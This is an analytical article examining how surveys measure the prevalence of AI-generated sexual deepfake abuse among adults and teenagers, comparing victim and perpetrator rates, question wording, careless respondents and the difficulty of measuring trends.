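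The wording of survey questions matters a lot. In Henry's earlier survey, more than half of the 957 victims also reported harm to their health and relationships, and over a third said they had been harassed as a result. Three surveys by overlapping teams have asked different questions about different experiences and found different patterns of harm. To find out whether AI fakes are worse than real images, researchers would have to give both groups of victims the same list of harms in the same survey and compare people who had experienced the same act.

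### What victims did

Most victims did several things in response. HealthDay gives figures for seven:

| Action | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Blocked the perpetrator on the platform | 69% |
| Reported the person to the platform | 57% |
| Gathered evidence | 55% |
| Confronted the perpetrator online | 55% |
| Asked a website to remove the content | 53% |
| Sought informal support from friends or family | 52% |
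| Deleted a social media account or changed privacy settings | 51% |

The percentages add up to 392, so the average victim took about four of the seven steps. Blocking was clearly the most common, which makes sense when most perpetrators are people the victim knows only online. The order of the other six means little because their percentages are close and each has a margin of error of about 6 points. The percentages include unsuccessful attempts, so a victim who asked for a removal and got no reply is counted in the 53%.

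The 53% figure for removal requests is surprisingly high. Only about 63% of victims said anyone had shared an image, so about 84% of that group must have asked for a removal if nobody else did. Some people may have contacted a website after a threat, before anything appeared. Others may have ticked a step they only considered or felt they should have taken. The news reports don't include a figure for how many victims went to the police.

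Victims of image-based abuse in general report it less often than victims of AI-generated abuse. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% had made a formal report, including to a platform, 14.3% had told someone without reporting it, and 30.9% had told nobody. Among those who answered, 46% had reported it, which is still below the 57% for AI-generated abuse, even though that figure counts only reports to platforms. The setting probably explains part of the difference. A victim who receives a fake through a social media account can report it there, but a woman whose husband secretly photographed her at home may have no platform to complain to.

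About half (52%) of the victims of AI-generated abuse sought support from friends or family. Some of the others reported the abuse to a company. Umbach and colleagues cite earlier studies of image-based abuse that found similar reluctance to tell other people. In one by Brighi and colleagues, 43.9% of victims had not spoken to anyone, most often because they were embarrassed. In another by Ruvalcaba and Eaton, about 73% had not turned to anyone for help, and some said this was because the abuse had not bothered them.

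## What people in the same survey said about making and viewing the images

The companion paper, by Umbach, Henry, Shelby, Stevens and Gonzalez-Pons, covers what respondents said about doing any of this to another adult and about viewing such images. If these answers contradicted the victims' answers, that would be a reason to question the survey.

### Who admitted it

In Hedrih's figures, 3.2% of respondents admitted abuse involving AI-generated images, 1.4% had used images altered without AI, 0.5% were unsure whether AI had been used, and 0.3% had threatened to share images that did not exist. If these groups do not overlap, 5.4% of respondents admitted some form of abuse with fake images, and AI-generated images account for about three fifths of that total. Roughly one in ten of those who had handled an actual image could not say whether AI had produced it.

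The country rates (6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US) correspond to about 290 respondents, half of them British. The results were probably weighted by population, in which case the 60 or so Americans count for nearly two thirds of the total. The results about perpetrators therefore rest on much less evidence than the full sample of 7,231 would provide.

Men, younger adults, non-white respondents and people with disabilities were more likely to report this behaviour, though Hedrih does not give rates for these groups. Less educated people also seemed more likely to report it, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, as did the gap between white and non-white respondents in the UK.

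In their ten-country survey from 2023, Umbach and colleagues found that 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women had made a sexual deepfake of someone. The rates for sharing one were 0.9% and 0.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

The American perpetration rate was also 2.6% in 2023. The lack of an increase is surprising because the tools had since spread and the earlier survey counted only deepfake videos. But with samples of this size, the surveys could have missed a real increase of up to about one percentage point by chance.

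### Why they said they did it

People who had made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who had shared images most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Some said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation (22% of creators and 26% of sharers) or make money (12% of creators and 20% of sharers).

The differences between creators and sharers may not mean much. Even with 150 people in each group, all counted equally, a figure of around 20% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. So the gap in the reputation figures could easily be due to chance, and the gap in the money figures is borderline.

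Perpetrators have a reason to choose the mildest explanation the survey offered. The same act can also be both "for fun" and "to destroy their reputation", if a group of friends finds it funny to humiliate someone. Flynn et al., who interviewed perpetrators and victims, warn that people's tendency to minimise the harm could undermine prevention. A perpetrator's motive is also a poor guide to the effect on the victim, who may not know that the sender meant the image as a joke.

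The figures for money as a motive look low, given that about half of the victims had received a threat. But not every threat is about money, and the published motives cover only making and sharing the images. Still, people who blackmail strangers for a living are unlikely to fill in a market research survey, or to admit to blackmail if they do.

### Viewing

Of all respondents, 18% had deliberately viewed AI-generated sexual images of real people, between five and six times as many as admitted making or sharing them. UNN reports that this figure excludes people who looked only to report an image or get it removed. The rate was 29% for men and 8% for women, so men made up nearly four fifths of viewers. Younger people, LGBTQ+ people, non-white respondents and people with disabilities were also more likely to have viewed the images.

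Curiosity was the most common reason, followed by sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to say they felt amused or aroused. Women were far more likely to feel empathy for the person shown, sadness about the world or disgust at the creator.

The question covered celebrities and influencers as well as ordinary people, so we can't tell from the 18% how many respondents had viewed a fake of a private individual. In the ten-country survey, 6.2% of respondents had viewed deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% had viewed it of ordinary people. Between 32% and 47% of the viewers in that survey had therefore seen deepfakes of ordinary people, depending on how many had viewed both kinds.

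Those earlier rates add up to at most 9.1%, half the later figure, but the difference doesn't show that viewing doubled. In 2023 the researchers put the question only to the 28.1% of respondents who knew at least a little about deepfakes, so the total left out anyone who had seen such a video but knew less than that. The later survey also asked about photos.

Umbach and her co-authors wrote of a "seeming normalization" of viewing. The 18% figure supports this by showing that viewing is common, but a single survey cannot show whether attitudes have changed. Henry and colleagues found that the same respondents strongly condemned the abuse, so some people probably disapprove of making these images but see little wrong with looking at them. This is consistent with the ten-country survey, in which respondents in every country rated viewing as the behaviour that least deserved to be a crime.

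### How 3.2% and 7% can both be true

More than twice as many people reported being victims as admitted being perpetrators. This is not a contradiction, because one person can target several others. If everyone involved lived in the three countries and answered truthfully, the two rates would be linked as follows:

average victims per perpetrator = (7 ÷ 3.2) × average perpetrators per victim

If each victim had one perpetrator, perpetrators would need to average about 2.2 victims each. A few prolific offenders could produce that average, for example if nine in ten perpetrators targeted one person each and the rest targeted about 13 each. But a victim can have several perpetrators, such as one person who makes an image and two who pass it on. If victims had an average of 1.5 perpetrators each, perpetrators would need to average 3.3 victims each.

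The number of victims per perpetrator would be lower if some perpetrators did not admit the behaviour or lived outside the three countries. If only half admitted it, the true rate of perpetration would be 6.4%, and an average of 1.1 victims each would account for all the victims. HealthDay reports that victims knew 56% of perpetrators only online. If all of these perpetrators lived elsewhere, the other victims would make up 3.1% of adults, almost exactly one for each admitted perpetrator. This close match is a coincidence, since many people known only online surely live in the same country as the victim.

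Other factors make the real gap larger. Victims who never learn of an image are missing from the 7%, although the person who made it may be in the 3.2%. People who make fakes of celebrities may also be in the 3.2%, but few celebrities answer online surveys. Careless answers also distort the perpetrator rate more, because it is lower. If 1% of the people who should have said no to each set of questions said yes, the true rates would be about 6.1% and 2.2%, or 2.7 victims per perpetrator. At 2%, the ratio would be more than four.

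Other surveys also find more victims than perpetrators, by varying amounts:

| Survey and type of abuse | Victims | Perpetrators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, sexual deepfake videos | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Three countries, AI-generated image-based abuse | 7% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Ten countries, threats with any intimate image | 14.5% | 4.8% | 3.0 |

The figures for threats come from *Sextortion*. Threats probably have the highest ratio because a blackmailer can send the same message to hundreds of people. Paul's *One in four Brits 'unconcerned' about AI deepfake porn images* reports that almost one in 20 people in Crest Advisory's British survey had made a deepfake of some kind, compared with the 7% who said they had appeared in a sexual one. The first figure includes harmless deepfakes, so the gap between people who made sexual deepfakes and people who appeared in them is probably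 wider than this.

The country results are harder to reconcile. If Australia's victimisation rate of 7.7% is the highest of the three, as one news report suggests, the UK has at most 1.3 victims for every admitted perpetrator, compared with 2.2 in Australia and at least 2.6 in the US. British perpetrators may target more people abroad, or British respondents may be more willing to admit what they did. More of the British respondents may also have answered carelessly, which would inflate the UK's perpetration rate in particular.

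### Partners or people known online

Perpetrators most often said they had targeted a current or former sexual partner, while victims most often said they knew the perpetrator only online. Some of this difference may come from the wording of the answers, since a partner someone met through an app and never saw in person would fit both.

Perpetrators' and victims' answers can also differ because one perpetrator can have many victims. Suppose 95 people each target a partner and five blackmailers each target 40 strangers. Then 95% of the perpetrators will name a partner as their target, but 68% of the victims will name a stranger. If the blackmailers never take the survey, the perpetrators' answers will make partners look like an even larger share of the targets.

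Secrecy could also widen the difference. Perpetrators can report fakes they kept to themselves, but the people shown in them can't, because they don't know about them. Targets of blackmail, by contrast, almost always know about it. The victims' answers therefore probably understate abuse by partners, while the perpetrators' answers understate abuse by strangers.

Partners were also the most common perpetrators in the ten-country survey. Döring and Le report that the victims and bystanders who post on Reddit about sexual deepfakes are mostly women, often from the perpetrator's own social circle. These posts may overrepresent cases where the victim knows the perpetrator, because someone betrayed by a partner may have more reason to ask strangers for advice than someone who has just blocked a scammer.

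### Why sharers named more men than women

Of the people who had shared AI images, 56% said the images showed men and 41% said they showed women. This fits the victims' answers, in which men reported the abuse far more often than women, but not the Reddit posts.

The 15-point gap could be due to chance. To rule that out, the survey would need about 160 sharers, all weighted equally. About 290 people admitted to at least one of the three acts, and only some of them were sharers. If the researchers weighted these 290 people by population, the whole group provides only about as much information as 140 equally weighted people.

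Partners were the most common targets, but the result also suggests that many targets were someone other than an opposite-sex partner, such as a friend, colleague or same-sex partner. In the ten-country survey, men were about 64% of those who had shared a sexual deepfake. If the same were true here and everyone had shared an image of an opposite-sex partner, about 64% of the images would show women. The actual figure is 41%. Partners could still be the largest category with, say, 30% of the answers.

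Joking among male friends is one plausible explanation, since "for fun" was the leading reason for sharing and more male than female victims found the images funny. But the 56% covers only sharing. Images that people make for themselves may well show mostly women, since most viewers are men and sexual gratification is one of the main reasons for viewing.

### Why the same groups report both

Men, younger adults, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities reported higher rates of both victimisation and perpetration, but the victims and perpetrators within each group may be different people. For example, if 10% of young men were victims and another 6% were perpetrators, young men would have high rates of both even if none of them were both victim and perpetrator.

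Refractor, a news site, reports that 85.2% of people in the ten-country survey who had threatened someone with any intimate image had also received such a threat, while SBS's *Deepfakes, blackmail and heartbreak* gives 82%. By the higher figure, perpetrators were nearly eight times as likely as everyone else to have been threatened (85% against 11%). Henry suggested that some of these cases were "tit-for-tat", with one person threatening another and being threatened in return. Researchers could test this by asking perpetrators whether the person they threatened had threatened them first.

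Another possibility is that some people are more exposed to this kind of abuse. Someone who uses dating apps and belongs to many group chats has more chances to become a victim and to pass an image on. Powell (2022), in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, found that online dating and taking or sending sexual images of oneself predicted victimisation. So did age, disability and having committed such abuse.

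Exposure alone is unlikely to produce an overlap as high as 85% between perpetrators and victims. If all the threats in the ten-country survey, both made and received, happened among a quarter of adults, and people in that quarter who made threats were just as likely to receive them as those who didn't, 58% of perpetrators would also be victims. To reach 85%, all the threats would have to happen among just 17% of adults. If exposure explains the group differences, they should shrink when researchers compare people who spend similar amounts of time online and use similar apps.

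Careless answering would produce the same pattern even if there were no abuse. If 1% of the three-country sample said yes to everything, those people would make up 14% of the recorded victims and 31% of the recorded perpetrators, and all of them would be counted as both. The Pew Research Center has found that "bogus respondents", who rush through online surveys for the reward, disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, so they could create false differences by age and ethnicity. People who tick yes to every question will also claim to have a disability, which could create a false difference by disability.

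One result from South Korea suggests that this concern is real. The university's press release on threats (Medianet, 2024) reports that 19.1% of South Korean women in the ten-country survey had been victims, and that 15.2% had been both victims and perpetrators. Taken literally, about four in five of the women who had received a threat had also made one. That is hard to believe, so either the two percentages have different bases or many of the answers were wrong. Umbach and colleagues also found an unusually high share of bisexual respondents in the South Korean sample. They saw this as a possible sign that the sample was unrepresentative, but careless clicking could also explain it.

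If careless answers explain the overlap between victims and perpetrators, it should mostly disappear once researchers remove the people who gave them, but those people are hard to identify. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods, and one of them, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, by the American survey company SSRS, recommends asking a probability sample the same questions at the same time. A much smaller overlap in that sample would make careless answering on the panel the most likely explanation. If the overlap were just as large, researchers could examine whether retaliation or exposure explains more of it.

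## Other surveys of adults and teenagers

In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for Umbach, Henry and their colleagues. This ten-country survey covered Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States, but not the UK. YouGov recruited people from its own panels to fill quotas for age, gender and region, and removed bots and people who rushed.

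Two papers from the survey give very different rates for what sounds like the same experience. In a 2024 paper on deepfakes, 1.2% of respondents said someone had made deepfake pornography of them. In a 2025 paper by Umbach and colleagues, 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Both papers use the same respondents, so the gap must come from the questions.

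### How the same people produced 1.2% and 8.0%

The 8.0% comes from asking everyone in the sample whether, since the age of 18, someone had created an image of them without permission, with their face or body "digitally altered to represent them in a nude or sexual way". That wording covers photos and videos, and both crude and convincing edits, but does not mention AI.

People who reported an altered image were then asked whether the content included a video and, if so, whether the video was a "deepfake". They could answer yes, no, don't know or prefer not to answer. Only people who said yes to both questions count towards the 1.2%.

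Eighty of every 1,000 respondents reported an altered image, and 12 remained in the count after the follow-up questions. The other 68 had only still pictures, had a video they didn't consider a deepfake, weren't sure, or declined to answer. A woman whose former boyfriend used AI to turn her holiday photo into a nude would be among the 68, because the result was a photo. So would a man who saw a few seconds of a fake video and didn't know how it was made.

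Many people were probably unsure, since 42.5% of the Americans and 36.8% of the Australians said they had never heard of deepfake pornography before the survey described it. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its rates may be too low because they leave out victims who were unsure or who wrongly said that a video was not a deepfake.

Follow-up questions also filter out careless answers. If 2% of respondents ticked "altered image" at random and then had a one in four chance of choosing yes at each later step, they would add two percentage points to the 8.0% but only about 0.1 to the 1.2%. The layout may have encouraged careless answers, since the researchers put all five types of abuse into a single grid, where it is easy to tick straight down a column. Umbach and colleagues think the grid also gave victims fewer chances to remember an incident than separate questions would have.

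The share of respondents who knew of an AI-made intimate image of themselves in 2023 was therefore probably between the two figures. Neither figure matches the definition in the 2026 study, which covers both photos and videos, but only if someone used AI.

The 2024 paper also gives a rate of 2.2% for deepfake victimisation of any kind, which covers making, sharing (1.3%) and threats (1.2%). The 7% figure covers the same three acts. The 8.0% figure covers only making, so its counterpart in the three-country survey is 4.3%.

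### Men, women and countries

Altered images were the least common of the five types of abuse in the ten-country survey. More people reported threats (14.5%), secret or unwanted photography and filming (14.2%), sharing (12.3%) and theft of images (9.7%). In total, 22.6% reported at least one type and 13.9% at least two.

Men and women reported abuse overall at almost the same rate, but men reported fakes more often:

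| Experience since age 18 | Men | Women | Men's rate relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image-based sexual abuse | 22.7% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Someone made a digitally altered image | 9.4% | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| Someone made a deepfake video | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.2 |
| Someone threatened to share a deepfake video | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| Someone shared a deepfake video | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 |

The differences in sharing and in abuse overall could be due to chance, but the differences in altered images, deepfake making and deepfake threats are too large for that. The difference in making is larger for deepfake videos than for altered images in general.

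Familiarity with the technology might explain why. In the same survey, 33% of men but 23% of women knew at least a little about deepfake pornography. If victims of each sex recognised deepfakes in proportion to those figures, men, who were 1.4 times as likely as women to report altered images, would be twice as likely to report deepfakes, close to the 2.2 times that the team found. In that case, men's altered images would have been no more likely than women's to be made with AI, but men would have been more likely to recognise its use. The same effect could account for part of the gap in the three-country survey, where 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported AI-generated abuse, if women there were more likely to answer that they didn't know whether someone had used AI.

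It cannot explain why men reported more altered images, because answering that question required no knowledge of AI. Umbach and colleagues point to blackmail, which several studies have found affects men more often. They add that women may be less likely to find out about some abuse, such as when men privately share images with friends.

The difference between women and men varied by country. South Korean women reported image-based sexual abuse more often than South Korean men (24.0% against 13.6%), while in Belgium men reported it more often than women (18.4% against 13.4%).

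Two of the countries, Australia and the United States, also appear in the three-country survey. In 2023 their results were:

| | Australia | United States | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deepfake victimisation | 3.7% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 95% range for that rate | 2.8–4.7% | 1.6–3.1% | 1.8–2.6% |
| Any image-based sexual abuse | 24.5% | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| Among women | 22.5% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
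| Among men | 26.6% | 24.8% | 22.7% |

Australia had the highest deepfake rate of the ten countries, about five times Belgium's 0.7%. Its lead over the United States is barely larger than chance would explain, and the two countries had almost the same overall rate of image-based sexual abuse. The combined 2.2% depends heavily on the American result, because the researchers weighted countries by population and Americans make up nearly half of the adults in the ten countries. The unweighted average is 1.9%.

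About 33% of people under 35 reported experiencing image-based sexual abuse, compared with 20% of those aged 35 to 49 and 13–14% of older groups. If the risk had stayed constant, older people would have reported more, since they have had more adult years in which it could happen. Either the risk has risen steeply for recent generations or older people forget, overlook or keep quiet about more of what happened to them. LGBTQ+ respondents reported abuse at nearly twice the rate of others (38.5% compared with 20.5%).

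### The police survey in England and Wales

Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police in April 2025. According to Paul and LiFO, 7% of respondents had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) summarised the survey's results that November.

Crest Advisory's own figures suggest a rate slightly below 7%. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the consultancy reported that 52 victims, or 51%, had reported the deepfake to the police. That implies about 102 victims, which is 6% of 1,700, whereas 7% would be 119. Weighting could explain the difference, or some victims may have skipped the question about reporting.

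In its submission, Crest describes the sample as nationally representative by gender, age, ethnicity and region, but warns against generalizing the results to the whole country because of how it designed the study. News reports that presented the 7% as a finding about the British public went beyond what Crest claimed.

Some of Crest's other percentages seem to describe only part of its sample. Desroches and colleagues write that 21% had viewed a sexual deepfake of a stranger and 14% one of somebody they knew, but the submission gives the numbers of people as 243 and 160, which are only 14% and 9% of the full sample. The higher percentages fit if they describe the 67% of respondents who had seen, or might have seen, a deepfake of any kind. If so, the 21% isn't directly comparable with the 18% of all adults in the three-country survey who had deliberately viewed AI-generated sexual images.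 Crest's figure may also include people who came across a deepfake by accident.

Besides the 79 people in the survey who had already made a deepfake of some kind, 182 said they had not but would. Of those 182, 51 (3% of the whole sample) wanted to make a sexual or intimate one of someone they knew. Most of them may never do it, and a few may have ticked the answer as a joke, but the number gives some idea of how many people might act if the tools became even easier to use.

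Crest also included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the three-country survey left out. YouGov's and Sago's panels are not probability samples. Better evidence is scarce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that harms such as AI-generated intimate imagery are well documented but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited".

### What teenagers report

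Researchers at Adelaide University and Queensland University of Technology surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. One in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI or had a friend who had, according to *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026).

The team asked respondents whether, before they turned 18, anyone had used the internet or a phone to "share sexual images of you without your consent". They also asked whether an adult had ever requested sexual talk or sexual images. They asked anyone who said yes to either question, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?" They asked similar questions about friends.

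The one in 25 (3.9%) figure therefore covers a much broader category than the 7% for adults. It includes friends, as well as adults who approached a child for sexual talk. When the researchers explained what they meant by AI, they also mentioned altered voices and chatbots, not just images. A man who used software to sound younger on a call to a 15-year-old would count, even though no one made a fake picture.

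The report's other figures allow a closer comparison. Someone had shared sexual images of 6.4% of respondents, and 26.0% of those victims said AI was involved. Multiplying the two gives 1.7% of all respondents, or one in 60. When approaches by adults that involved AI are also counted, 2.2% had personally experienced at least one of the two. The share rises to 3.9% when friends' experiences are included.

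When a survey counts friends' experiences, the rate it finds depends partly on how many friends people have and how much they tell one another. If 2% of teenagers were victims and each teenager would hear about anything that happened to any of five friends, about 11% would report a case involving themselves or a friend. Counting friends raised the actual rate by much less, probably because many victims tell nobody. Cubitt and colleagues reasonably conclude that they undercounted friends' experiences. Even a complete count would not show what share of teenagers are victims, because several people can report the same friend.

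The 1.7% could be too low for other reasons. The question covered only sharing, so it missed unshared fakes and threats that weren't carried out. The researchers also counted "don't know" and "prefer not to say" as no AI involvement. Some teenagers may not think of a fake as a sexual image "of you".

The rate could also be too high, because it rests on only about 30 people and a few careless answers could inflate it. The researchers removed 16 respondents, less than 1% of those who finished, for duplicate entries, rushing or failed attention checks. The Pew Research Center found far more bogus answers among young adults on an online panel. If ten of the 30 answered carelessly, the true rate would be about 1.1%.

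#### Boys and girls

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that abuse with AI "disproportionately targeted boys". Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved. But girls were more likely to be victims in the first place, and this offsets most of the difference:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shared sexual images of them | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Share of those victims who said AI was involved | 19.7% | 37.5% |
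| Victims of image sharing with AI, as a share of everyone | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Victims of either type with AI, as a share of everyone | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the published rates. They represent about 13 girls and 18 boys for image sharing, and about 15 girls and 27 boys for both types combined. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The survey shows that AI played a part in a larger share of boys' cases, but not that boys were more likely than girls to experience AI-related abuse. The gap between men and women in the three-country survey of adults, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

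#### Why the results for minors range so widely

Other surveys have produced very different numbers. In a study of 557 American teenagers, 36.3% said they had appeared in an AI-generated sexual image. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2026 that in one year people had turned photos of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. In some of those countries, this happened to one child in 25.

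| Survey | Sample | Period | Experience counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18 | Before age 18 | Respondent or friend: images shared or approach by an adult, with AI | 3.9% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Same | Before age 18 | Respondent only: images shared or approach by an adult, with AI | About 2.2% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Same | Before age 18 | Respondent only: images shared, with AI | About 1.7% |
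| American study | 557 teenagers | Ever | Respondent shown in an AI-generated sexual image | 36.3% |
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | Past year | Photos of the child turned into a sexual deepfake | At least 1.2 million children; about 4% in some countries |

The highest percentage in the table is about 21 times the lowest. Almost none of this difference is due to chance, because with 557 people the margin of error on 36.3% is about four points.

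Wording explains some of the gap. The three Australian rows come from one survey of the same teenagers, but the result more than doubles when the criteria for who and what to include change. The American study also counted images that nobody had shared. Still, teenagers can only report images they know about, and they probably most often find out because someone has shown the image to others. Even if every Australian whose sexual images someone had shared was the victim of a fake, the rate would be 6.4%, less than a fifth of the American rate.

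The choice of participants can make a larger difference. If teenagers who have appeared in a fake were ten times as likely as others to take part in a study on the subject, the study would find a rate of 36% when the true rate was 5.4%. An invitation that mentions AI and nudity could have this effect, particularly if it appears on websites where such images circulate.

The 36.3% figure can be compared with the share of teenagers who say they make such images. Only 1.7% of the Australian respondents said they had used AI to generate pornographic content, and some of that content may have shown nobody real. If the American rate of victimisation applied in Australia, each of these teenagers would need to have made images of about 21 others. Someone who targets a whole class could do that, but it is not possible as an average. Some teenagers who made images will have denied it, some makers are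 adults, and American teenagers may behave differently. Even so, a national rate of more than a third of all teenagers is hard to believe.

UNICEF's "one in 25" and the Australian "one in 25" measure different things. UNICEF counted children who were shown in a deepfake during a single year. The Australian figure covers a whole childhood and also includes friends and other kinds of abuse. A yearly rate of 4% would be more serious, since the share of children ever affected would be higher.

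#### Teenagers and the 7%

The 7% figure for adults includes none of this abuse because it counts only what happened after people turned 18. Many people of this generation first experience image-based abuse before then. Among the Australian teenagers whose sexual images someone had shared, with or without AI, the median age at the first incident was 14.

But the effect on the adult total is small, because few of today's adults were under 18 when the tools existed. Suppose people aged 18 to 24 are an eighth of all adults, and 4% of them were victims only before they turned 18. Counting those victims would raise the total from 7.0% to 7.5%. The effect will grow as more people who had access to the tools at school reach adulthood. A survey that asked adults about their whole lives and recorded their age at the first incident would count both groups separately.

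### Has the abuse become more common?

A single survey cannot establish that AI-generated image-based abuse is "becoming more common", as some headlines described it, or that it has tripled, even though 7% is about three times the 2.2% from 2023. Henry said it was unclear how fast the problem was growing.

The two surveys differ in several ways besides their dates. The researchers switched from YouGov's panels to Sago's, dropped eight countries and added the UK. The earlier rate covers only videos that victims identified as deepfakes, while the later one also covers photos.

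Comparing rates within the same country removes one of these differences. Australia's rate roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.7%, and the American rate roughly tripled, from 2.3% to probably around 7%. Chance cannot explain either increase, but the change in wording might.

Whether the rate for making an image rose or fell depends on which earlier figure is used. The 4.3% in the later survey is more than three and a half times the earlier 1.2% for deepfake videos, but little more than half the 8.0% for altered images. A fair comparison would need the share of people in 2023 who had had an AI photo or video made of them, which the earlier survey did not measure.

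If AI was involved in a quarter of the altered images that people reported in 2023, the rate was 2.0% and has since doubled. If it was involved in slightly more than half, the rate was already 4.3% and has not changed. In the later survey, AI accounted for about 63% of the fakes that perpetrators admitted to. That share was probably lower in 2023, when the tools were less widespread, so the rate has likely risen, though by an unknown amount.

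Greater awareness of deepfake pornography would also raise the measured rate. In 2023, only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about it. If, for example, 30% of victims recognised the use of AI then and 60% do now, the measured rate would double even if the number of victims had not changed.

Even a real increase in the 7% would not necessarily mean that abuse had become more frequent, because the share of people ever affected builds up over time. If 1% of adults became victims for the first time each year, that share would rise from 2% to 4% in two years with no change in the yearly rate.

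#### Earlier comparisons that went wrong

Such comparisons can easily mislead, as research on image-based sexual abuse in general shows. Umbach and colleagues found that 15.9% of Australians in 2023 had had intimate images shared without consent, an apparent increase of nearly half from the 11.0% in a 2017 report by the country's online safety regulator. But 24.5% of Australian adults in 2023 had experienced at least one of five types of abuse, which is almost a third lower than the 35.2% of Australians aged 16 to 64 who had experienced at least one of three types in a survey from before the pandemic. Umbach and colleagues advise caution about comparing studies, but their introduction describes the overall rate of 22.6% as an increase on earlier rates.

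Asking the same question again is not enough either. Cubitt and colleagues took theirs from the Australian Child Maltreatment Study, whose researchers had interviewed people by telephone in 2021. Five years later the results were:

| Before age 18 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Girls: someone shared sexual images | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Boys: someone shared sexual images | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Girls: sexual approach by an adult | 26.3% | 14.6% |
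| Boys: sexual approach by an adult | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Everyone: either experience | 21.3% | 14.9% |

Cubitt and colleagues say the two sets of estimates align, allowing for small differences in sampling. Girls did report more abuse than boys both times, but the total fell by 30% from 21.3%, and the later estimate's margin of error (13.3% to 16.6%) is well below the earlier figure. The whole decline was among girls, whose rate of approaches by adults almost halved.

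The change from telephone interviews to an online panel is at least as plausible an explanation for this large fall as a real decline. The 2026 sample was also very young, and a 16-year-old still has up to two years before turning 18 in which something could happen. If a change of method can hide or create a six-point difference on identical questions, it could also create the five-point difference between 2.2% and 7%.

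#### What a reliable trend would need

To measure growth, researchers would have to repeat the three-country survey with the same questions, countries, recruitment and checks for careless answers. Both surveys would contain errors, but most would cancel out when the results were compared. If 2% of non-victims say yes by mistake in both years, the difference between the years is still about right. It would be wrong only if the error rate changed, for example because more bogus respondents had joined the panel.

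Researchers would also need to ask about the past 12 months, so that old cases did not hide a change in new ones. They should separate photos from videos, describe each act in plain words, and include a follow-up question about AI with a "don't know" option. They could then check whether a rise in AI cases was matched by a fall in "don't know" answers, which would point to greater awareness rather than more abuse.

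Two surveys as large as this one would also be too small to reliably detect a rise from 7% to 8%. After allowing for unequal weights, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points. The surveys could measure the share of people affected in the past year more precisely, because it would be lower. If that share started at 2%, they could detect a rise to about 2.7%.

Umbach and colleagues suggest it would be cheaper to add questions on image-based sexual abuse to existing government surveys, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey in the United States and the Personal Safety Survey in Australia. Governments repeat these surveys and use probability samples, so this would address the problems of both recruitment and timing. Respondents might be less willing to disclose sexual abuse to a government interviewer than on a website, which would lower the reported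 rates. This would have little effect on measured trends as long as their reluctance stayed the same.

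## Counts of images, websites and complaints

Surveys depend on people knowing what happened to them and answering truthfully. Researchers can avoid both problems by counting the images or the requests for them. But one person can appear in hundreds of images, and an image that stays on someone's phone isn't counted.

### Who appears in publicly posted fakes

A 2019 count found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This figure often comes up in discussions of deepfakes and is easy to mistake for the share that show women. The same count found that all the content on the five most popular sites for pornographic deepfakes targeted women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2023 count by the website Home Security Heroes, in which 99% of the victims were women. Both counts date from when a convincing fake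 took skill and many photographs of the target, which made celebrities the easiest people to depict.

Some newer studies count tools or requests instead of images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined 2,083 downloadable AI models, each intended to produce pictures of an identifiable person, and found that 2,008 (96%) targeted women. Most of the models did not openly advertise a sexual use, and one model can produce thousands of images or none. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 323 paid requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 of women and 31 of men. Only 24 requests were sexual, and 23 of those were for deepfakes of women.

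*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains the latest large count of images. The researchers collected 3,661 discussion threads from a public message board where anonymous users ask one another for sexual fakes. In 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, or about 590 items a day. Software sorted the images. The researchers checked 200 of the videos by hand, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all the videos as fakes.

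Private individuals appeared in 55.8% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues describe this as a shift away from celebrities. Part of the difference must come from the choice of site, because the earlier research used a site that allowed only celebrities as targets, and the message board has no such rule.

The 55.8% also depends on software that classified people as celebrities or private individuals, counting anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. The software was right for 88 of 100 test images. If it misclassified both groups at the same rate, the true share of private individuals would be about 58%. If all its mistakes were minor celebrities classified as private, the share would be about 44%.

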